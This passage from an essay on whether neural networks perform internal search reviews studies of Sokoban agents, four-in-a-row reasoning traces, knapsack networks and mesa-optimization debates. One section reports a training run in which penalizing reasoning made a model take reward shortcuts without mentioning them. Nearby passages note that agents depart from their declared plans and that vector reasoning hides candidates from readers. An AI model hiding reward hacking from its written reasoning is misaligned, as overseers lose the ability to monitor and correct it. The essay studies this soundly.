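*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) compares two models trained from the same base model on the same games. One, Agima, proposes a move, generates a picture of the position that should result, and continues from that picture. The other outputs moves without pictures. Both learned Sokoban from levels with two boxes. On levels with four boxes, where they received the real board after every five moves, Agima solved 40% and the other model 2%. The DRC can solve four-box levels without recording intermediate positions, by carrying activations from one step to the next, but its training included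 levels with four boxes.

### Search trees in four-in-a-row

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what language models write while playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 grid, and the first to get four in a line wins. Models are less likely to have memorized this game than chess. The researchers had 27 models play 1,404 games. Thirteen returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete reasoning texts.

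GPT-5 turned each text into a tree of the moves the model had explicitly considered, with the model's possible moves at the first level, the opponent's replies at the second and so on. A person did the same for 140 of the texts. The two trees matched exactly in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed by about one move.

The trees were shallow, averaging 1.78 moves ahead across models and 3.48 for the deepest-searching model, counting each player's turn as one move. Earlier research estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, with experts looking further than beginners. The comparison is rough because those researchers inferred depth from the moves people played. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and after accounting for this, Chen and colleagues detected no effect of depth on winning. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two levels of reasoning effort,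 and it wrote larger trees and won more games at the higher level.

The researchers then asked which rule best predicts a model's move from its tree. All the rules used the same kind of formula to value a position, based mainly on how many pieces each player had in a line. A full-tree rule values the positions at the ends of the tree and works backwards, assuming that each player makes the best move available. A myopic rule values only the position immediately after each first move. A mixed rule combines them. For a first move followed by possible replies, it gives

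V = (1 − γ) · (value before the reply) + γ · (value after the opponent's best reply).

Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5 to the model, but the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth 1 and 4. Move B leads to a position worth 3, and the text mentions no replies to it. The myopic rule favours A. The full-tree rule gives A a value of 1, because the opponent would choose the reply that is worse for the model, so it favours B. The mixed rule gives A a value of 5 − 4γ, so it favours B when γ is above 0.5.

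The myopic rule made better predictions than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to 0 for every model. With a more general formula for valuing positions, it was still 0 for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three. A few models may therefore make some use of the deeper moves they write about.

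A search can be one move deep, so a model that ignores those moves can still be searching. If it lists eight moves, evaluates the position after each and plays the best, it has generated, scored and selected candidates. But some models listed only a few moves, and knowing which moves were on the list already helped a lot to predict their choice. Much of the work of finding a good move had gone into proposing the candidates, as it does in a program with a good generator.

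### Cutting out parts of the text

To test whether the written reasoning influences the move, Chen and colleagues removed paragraphs from the reasoning of three models, then had each model output a move from its shortened text without writing any more reasoning. A branch here means everything the model wrote about one possible first move.

| Removed from the text | Turns in which the move changed |
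|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and the largest rejected branch | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| The final decision and the chosen branch | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that discuss only first moves put back | 2.5% to 4.5% |

Removing the chosen branch often changes the move, so the written reasoning does affect the choice. But in 40% to 68% of turns, depending on the model, the model chose the same move even after the whole written case for it was removed. It may have worked the move out again from the board, or the remaining description of threats may have suggested it. The model may also have favoured the move before it wrote anything.

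Deleting a losing candidate from a real search wouldn't change the result, so the tiny effect of removing a rejected branch doesn't establish that models list alternatives without actually searching among them.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the last row that deeper look-ahead has almost no effect on the choice. But a paragraph that sums up a branch, for example by saying that a move looks strong, may name only the first move. The researchers would then have put it back into the text with the other paragraphs about first moves, even if the model had considered several replies to reach this verdict. So the experiment shows that a model hardly needs the deeper analysis once the rest of the branch is there, but the analysis could still have shaped the verdict. The better fit of the myopic rule is separate evidence against this possibility, though it depends on how well the researchers' formula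 captures how the models value positions. Chen and colleagues add that ignoring distant moves might be sensible if a model often gets them wrong.

A more direct test would keep all the candidates and change one score, which is much easier to do in text than in activations. If a researcher raised the written total for the town route above the others, a model that relies on these totals should answer "river". If it still answers "town", it may have chosen that route earlier or measured it again from the map.

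Probes could help separate these explanations by showing how much of the choice is present before the model writes its reasoning. In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the activations carried some information about the next move before the model wrote its reasoning, and a good deal more after it finished.

### Checking a verdict against what happens

A written verdict may also be wrong, and in a game like Sokoban, researchers can check it by carrying out the plan. One version of Agima learned first from examples that either followed a single plan or compared two complete plans, and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded only solved levels. After this training, the model usually generated one plan and judged its outcome. It generated a second plan only if it judged that the first would fail, and sometimes went on to a third. This fits Newell and Simon's description of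 generating and testing, with a yes-or-no test and a search that stops at the first plan to pass.

The table covers the cases where the model generated a second plan. It compares how often the model judged that its first plan would fail with how often that plan failed when the researchers ran it. "Deadlock" levels contain pushes that make the puzzle unsolvable some moves later, and "fork" levels offer several reasonable-looking moves, some of which lead to dead ends.

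| Levels | Judged to fail, before reinforcement learning | Failed | Judged to fail, after 200 training steps | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 31.7% | 61.0% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 55.4% | 81.1% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Fork, 3 boxes | 53.5% | 73.2% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Fork, 4 boxes | 57.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 100% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model was too optimistic about its plans. Depending on the type of level, at least 20% to 29% of its verdicts must have been wrong, because the two percentages differ by that much. After the training, 120 of the 123 plans that it rejected (98%) did fail. But the model now wrote a second plan only after rejecting the first, so the figures leave out every first plan that it accepted. Some of those may have failed, so we can't conclude that 98% of all its verdicts were right.

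The designers also tested whether a version of the model that follows a single plan uses its pictures. On four-box Sokoban levels, it solved 40% with its own pictures, 43% with correct pictures, 1% when they replaced the pictures with grey squares, and none when they replaced them with the last real view of the board. These results show that the content of the pictures guides the moves that follow. Since this version doesn't compare plans, the test can't show whether a verdict determines which plan the model chooses.

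### What the text can leave out

A model could choose the town route first and then list the other two because good answers in its training data usually discuss alternatives. The river route would appear in the text even though the model never considered choosing it, and the model's verdict on it would follow from the choice already made. This would be hard to notice, because a model that had compared all three routes could write the same text.

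Conversely, something can affect the answer without appearing in the text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, separate from the company's production models, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning reward without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

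Training can remove a topic from a model's written reasoning while the model continues to act on it. Taking a shortcut isn't the same as considering and rejecting a candidate, but the result suggests that counting the candidates in the text may miss options that affected the output.

What a model writes can also differ from what it does next. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had language models write a plan for a task, such as fixing a bug or using a website, and then carry it out one action at a time. On three of four benchmarks, the models completed the steps of their plan in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On simulated household tasks, one model kept to about half of its plans with four or five steps and to none with eight or more. Departing from a plan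 can be sensible when circumstances change, but it means the plan a model selects in writing may not be the one that determines its actions.

Each pass can use more than the words written so far, because attention draws on activations at earlier positions. These activations can hold information that a reader wouldn't get from the word written there. For example, the activations at the word "river" might hold an estimate of the route's length that the model never writes down. A model could therefore compare routes partly in its activations while its text mentions only one of them.

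### Which system does the searching?

Software outside the network chooses each token and adds it to the text, but it doesn't treat the routes as candidates. If the model uses its written comparison, the network proposes the routes, measures them and names the shortest over many passes. The searcher is then the network running repeatedly on a growing text, and no single pass has to contain a search. This meets the 2019 requirement that a search be internal only if the text counts as part of the system. The text does the same job as the activations that the DRC carries from step to step, which is a good reason to count it.

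Models that reason in vectors instead of words avoid this question, because they carry forward only activations. Coconut works this way. The Coconut paper claims that one vector can hold several lines of reasoning. If so, a network could extend many paths at once. The evidence for this is stronger in small models trained from scratch than in models that had already learned ordinary language. If such a model does compare paths, the search clearly happens inside the network, but researchers lose the readable list of candidates that made written reasoning attractive.

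This kind of reasoning may be spreading. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), citing TechCrunch and The Information, reports that OpenAI planned to use a technique called "recurrent depth" in its Astra model so that it could reason outside the usual sequence of steps. The term normally means running the same layers several times before producing a token. Such a network could run one evaluation circuit on a different candidate each time, so it wouldn't need a separate copy of the circuit for each candidate.

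In other systems, a program runs a language model several times and picks one of the results. Oota and colleagues built one that has the model write several plans, carries out each separately, and uses a judge with a list of criteria to choose the best outcome. It did better on the simulated household tasks than their other ways of organizing a plan. In Wentworth's terms, it searches in the territory rather than in a map, because it finds out what a plan leads to by trying it. This works only where the program can return to the same starting situation for every plan.

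Suppose such a program collects five answers to the question about the station, and each run of the model considers only one route. Only the program as a whole then compares the answers. A consistent way to decide where the search happens is to find the smallest system that generates the candidates, scores them and selects among them.

| Arrangement | What generates candidates | What scores them | What selects | Smallest system that searches |
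|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison in written reasoning | Network | Network | Network | Network with its growing text |
| Comparison in vectors | Network | Network | Network | Network alone |
| Several runs and a judge | Network | Judge, which may be the same network | Outside program | Program with everything it runs |

More than one row can apply at once. If each of the five runs contains its own written comparison of routes, the program is searching among the results of other searches.

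Training can teach a model to do a search that previously needed outside software. In several earlier systems, an outside program ran a tree search and used a language model to propose moves or evaluate positions. Agima's Sokoban training examples came from ordinary search software, which found alternative plans and labelled each one as solved, unfinished or deadlocked. The trained model then generated and judged plans without that software.

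## Is there a line between search and a collection of heuristics?

The Sokoban network and Leela both seem to mix elements of search with heuristics. Some researchers expected such mixtures and concluded that whether a network searches is not a yes-or-no question.

### A messy stack of heuristics

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, written in the winter of 2022, describes a change in its authors' view of what a network that optimizes would contain. They had originally imagined something like Monte Carlo tree search or gradient descent, but came to expect "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities", spread through the network rather than in a separate module.

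Their analogy is a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster relies on heuristics shaped by years of play, including many hours of working through possible moves. The choice approximates what a search would find, although the grandmaster isn't searching in that second. Strong players also take shortcuts when they have more time. A player who already knows the best play for the next five rounds doesn't need to work it out.

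The authors gave several reasons to expect the same of networks. A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, and a network that could run only one step of tree search per layer would probably do worse than one that used heuristics. A feedforward network would also need a copy of the search procedure in every layer, so it could make better use of the space by storing compressed heuristics, even if these failed in rare cases. Good heuristics are also enough for most tasks.

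A commenter questioned the argument about space, suggesting that networks might be able to spare the space for the copies because they store features in overlapping directions, especially if the search helped with many tasks. One of the authors still doubted that copying would be efficient, but was very uncertain. The post also says that its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. The DRC reuses its weights at every step, so the arguments don't straightforwardly apply to it.

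On this view, GPT-2 does a little optimization, GPT-3 does more and GPT-4 more still, and there is no definite point at which optimization begins. The post describes this as encouraging because it would give researchers time to study weak optimizers before strong ones. But it doesn't say how to measure the amount of optimization, and counting candidates gives implausible results.

### How the predictions have fared

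The post also makes falsifiable predictions. It predicts that networks trained on certain problems will not solve them with an algorithm that repeats one procedure, even though people do.

One example is the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. A standard method, dynamic programming, fills in a table. Let V(i, c) be the highest value obtainable from the first i items with a weight limit of c. If item i has weight w and value v, and it fits, then

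V(i, c) = max[V(i − 1, c), V(i − 1, c − w) + v].

The method fills every entry in the table by the same rule, comparing the best result without the item to the best result with it. The post predicted that networks would not rediscover it. A commenter expected that they would if they had more layers than the largest weight. One author replied that such a finding would change their view "quite a bit".

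In *KNARsack*, Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025) trained networks on knapsack problems with up to 16 items and a weight limit of up to 16. The networks apply the same weights at every step. One learned only from correct answers. Another system used two networks, one trained to fill in the dynamic programming table and the other to read the solution from it. The figures are the share of problems for which each system found exactly the right set of items.

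| Items | Weight limit | Trained on answers only | Trained on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 38.5% | 90.1% |
| 32 | 32 | 0% | 51.0% |
| 64 | 64 | 0% | 0% |

The first network probably had not learned dynamic programming, since it failed on most problems of a size it had trained on. This fits the prediction, but the researchers tested only the networks' answers, not the algorithms inside them. The result also suggests that being able to reuse weights isn't enough for a network to learn such a method. Even the network that read the solution from the table tended to learn a shortcut. It did worse on larger problems when it also received the items' values, which it didn't need.

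The post made the same prediction about mazes, where the evidence is mixed. The graph-searching transformers that Saparov and colleagues studied merge sets in layer after layer, and the one that Brinkmann and colleagues studied climbs a tree one edge per layer. Both repeat a procedure without recurrence, contrary to the prediction, although neither clearly ranks candidates by score. But *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that predicts shortest paths using distances between vectors that represent the graph's edges. So networks trained on similar problems can learn quite different methods.

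Chess fits the post's description better. The future moves that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela suggest something like search, while its specialized attention heads and its late preference for safe moves look more like heuristics. Playing strength doesn't distinguish the two. The post notes that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, has a rating of 3055 without its tree search, which the authors put above the best human players. They accept that the network could reach this rating either by simulating moves or by using heuristics that approximate search.

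The authors also predicted that a general model such as GPT-3 would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one tree search algorithm can play both. Studies of Leela and the DRC can't test this, because each network plays only one game.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, who wrote *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, drew the line according to when the optimization happens: during training for an amortized optimizer, or on the case at hand for a direct one. A commenter suggested simple formulas for the two. For an input x, a direct optimizer returns

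argmin L(y), over all available options y,

where L is the loss. An amortized optimizer returns

f(x),

where training has chosen the function f to keep the loss low on its examples. The first formula compares options for the present case, but the second doesn't mention any.

According to Millidge, a direct optimizer with unlimited computing power would find the best answer, while an amortized one would still give only the best estimate that its training data supported. A tree search can play chess arbitrarily well given only the rules and enough computation, whereas an amortized player has to learn from millions of games.

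Another writer's 2023 summary, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, describes the two kinds of optimization as ends of a spectrum. One reader objected that a direct optimizer "sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer". This is largely right, since Millidge himself restated the 2019 question as whether amortized optimization tends to create direct optimizers inside the learned function. His distinction adds more to the account of heuristics, because it explains where they come from and why they might fail on unfamiliar inputs.

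Another reader raised a version of the triviality objection, pointing out that a transformer can also end with an argmax. The reader suggested that direct optimizers might differ by having a simple evaluation function that never changes, which is close to requiring the same machinery for every candidate. The reader also imagined a learner that can become either a standard optimization algorithm or something random, and keeps whichever does better on its data. It would learn from examples and end up as a direct optimizer, so we can't tell whether a network is a direct optimizer just from knowing that it learned its method from data.

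Millidge doubted that current networks could easily contain powerful direct optimizers. A commenter replied that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires, and that feedforward networks can compute many different things.

Many systems combine search and heuristics, including AlphaGo, and Leela when its tree search is on. One commenter imagined a similar system for acting in the world. A language model would propose a few abstract steps and predict their outcomes, and an optimizer would choose among those steps instead of comparing thousands of small movements.

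Such a system searches, but its comparison contributes less as its proposals get better, as in the eight queens programs. The importance of a comparison can therefore be a matter of degree even when the system clearly makes one.

Training can also replace a comparison with a learned habit. In rejection sampling, a language model writes several answers, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) scores them, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning can instead use the same reward model to train the language model to write high-scoring answers on its first attempt. Only rejection sampling compares answers each time someone asks a question.

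### Hudson's doubts

Rubi Hudson, who defined search broadly as turning sets of options into new sets until one action remains, was more pessimistic. In a post published in 2024 but mostly written in 2022, he concluded that looking for search in networks may raise too many conceptual problems to be worth pursuing.

The line is hard to draw partly because search algorithms have so little in common. Some generate random options and use the best to guide the next round. Gradient descent keeps changing a single option, while binary search starts with all the options and discards half at each step. The options may be actions, final outcomes or points in between, such as a narrow passage in a maze. A search can mix these types, so its options may not be directly comparable.

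The same step can also be described in several ways. For example, merging two options into one is equivalent to changing one and deleting the other. Researchers could therefore understand exactly what a network does on one input and still disagree about which algorithm it uses and how it will behave on other inputs. Hudson thought a narrow definition of search might miss the network's method, while a broad one gives researchers too little to look for. Even if researchers find search, they might not learn the network's goal, because many forms of search don't have one consistent objective.

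Hudson suggested looking for individual steps instead, such as evaluating or modifying options. Du and Chung's list of findings about the Sokoban network similarly has separate entries for refining a plan over time, revising poor routes and extending several partial plans in parallel. Researchers can check each entry without first agreeing on whether the whole process is a search. But Hudson also thought that finding one such step would be strong evidence of search, which seems too optimistic because even an ordinary classifier evaluates its labels. Researchers also need to know how the steps fit together.

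One commenter proposed a test for chess networks. If a network generates many continuations and then prunes them, probes might find the bad ones more easily in earlier layers than in later ones. Sandmann and colleagues later found thousands of puzzles in which Leela favours the correct move at an intermediate layer but then switches to a worse one, so later layers don't always remove the worse options.

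Another reader thought hidden search mattered less than the kind anyone can request by asking a language model to list ten options, rate them and choose the best. A reply agreed that this kind of search is easier to identify, but said its power is hard to judge without understanding the network's internals.

Hudson's argument is stronger against a general-purpose detector that would recognize any search in any network than against studies of particular networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found that route segments in the Sokoban network grow and suppress one another, although this process isn't a standard search algorithm. They didn't need a definition that covers every kind of search, because they had a specific mechanism to test. Hudson accepted that looking for a specific kind of search might be worth trying.

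### Blocking an option

Clear cases of search and of heuristics can behave differently even if the boundary between them is vague. In the eight queens puzzle, for example, the fixed recipe always puts the queens in rows 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 1, 7 and 5. Forbidding the square in the first column and second row makes the recipe fail, although 84 of the 92 solutions remain. Wirth's program can treat that square as unsafe and find one of the remaining solutions.

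A slightly broader rule can handle this change without trying squares one by one. If the recipe uses the forbidden square, the new rule turns the arrangement upside down, putting the queens in rows 7, 5, 3, 1, 6, 8, 2 and 4. The two arrangements share no squares, so at least one of them always works when a single square is forbidden.

| Forbidden squares | Recipe | Recipe with upside-down rule | Wirth's program |
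|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Any one of the 64 squares | Fails for 8 of them | Always succeeds | Always succeeds |
| Rows 2 and 7 of the first column | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

An experimenter who forbids only one square at a time cannot tell the broader rule from Wirth's program by checking whether each finds a solution. Forbidding two squares reveals the difference, because 76 solutions remain and the rule finds none of them.

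The broader rule is also a borderline case. It checks one stored arrangement and switches to another if the first is unusable. We could describe this as a rule with an exception or as a search with two candidates. If the rule stored all 92 solutions and checked them in turn, it would succeed whenever a solution existed, but it would then be generating and testing candidates, with the list as its generator.

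A lookup table could avoid such checks by storing an answer for each pattern of forbidden squares. It would need 64 entries for one forbidden square, 2,016 for two and 7,624,512 for five. A short rule might replace some of these entries, as the upside-down rule does. So if a network copes with a blocked option, that is evidence that it compares options, but it doesn't prove it.

### Changing the objective

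A system can also respond to new objectives without comparing options. Suppose a network has learned to estimate how many turns a scrambled Rubik's Cube is from being solved. Those estimates are little help in reaching a different pattern. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) describes networks that take both the current state and the goal as inputs, so one network can make estimates for many goals.

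A search program can use these estimates to choose which states to explore. If someone glued one face of the cube in place, the program could immediately leave out turns of that face. The network's estimates would still be based on a cube that allows those turns, so they might guide the search badly until the network was trained further.

*Searching for Goals* studies a small agent trained by reinforcement learning in a toy environment. The researchers looked inside it for information about goals and tried to make it pursue different ones. They concluded that it had reflexes they could at least partly redirect, but no redirectable long-term, goal-directed reasoning. An agent that heads for a new target may therefore be following only a rule that takes the target as an input.

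### The cost of broader rules

A commenter on *Selection vs Control* doubted that we can learn much about behaviour from such distinctions, because a robot built with one mental strategy can emulate one built with another, though the two may differ in efficiency. For a network of limited size, that difference can determine which method is feasible. In the discussion of *malign generalization without internal search*, another commenter similarly said that a large enough lookup table could in principle do without search, but probably couldn't compete with agents that search.

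*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives a simple model of this trade-off. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization and has to prepare a system for N kinds of situation, each requiring a different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation, and divide the rest among separate rules. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000, and a search that contributes 10 bits costs 500 to build.

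| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation with rules only | Bits per situation with search and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 |

Rules alone are better for 10 kinds of situation, but the search is worth including for 100. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable. One is that a policy for one situation doesn't help in another, and the upside-down rule is a counterexample. But when solutions have little in common, a rule that covers more cases needs more training and more space. A small network that handles many unfamiliar combinations of blocked options and new objectives is therefore more likely to be comparing options than a large one that handles only changes that appeared in its training.
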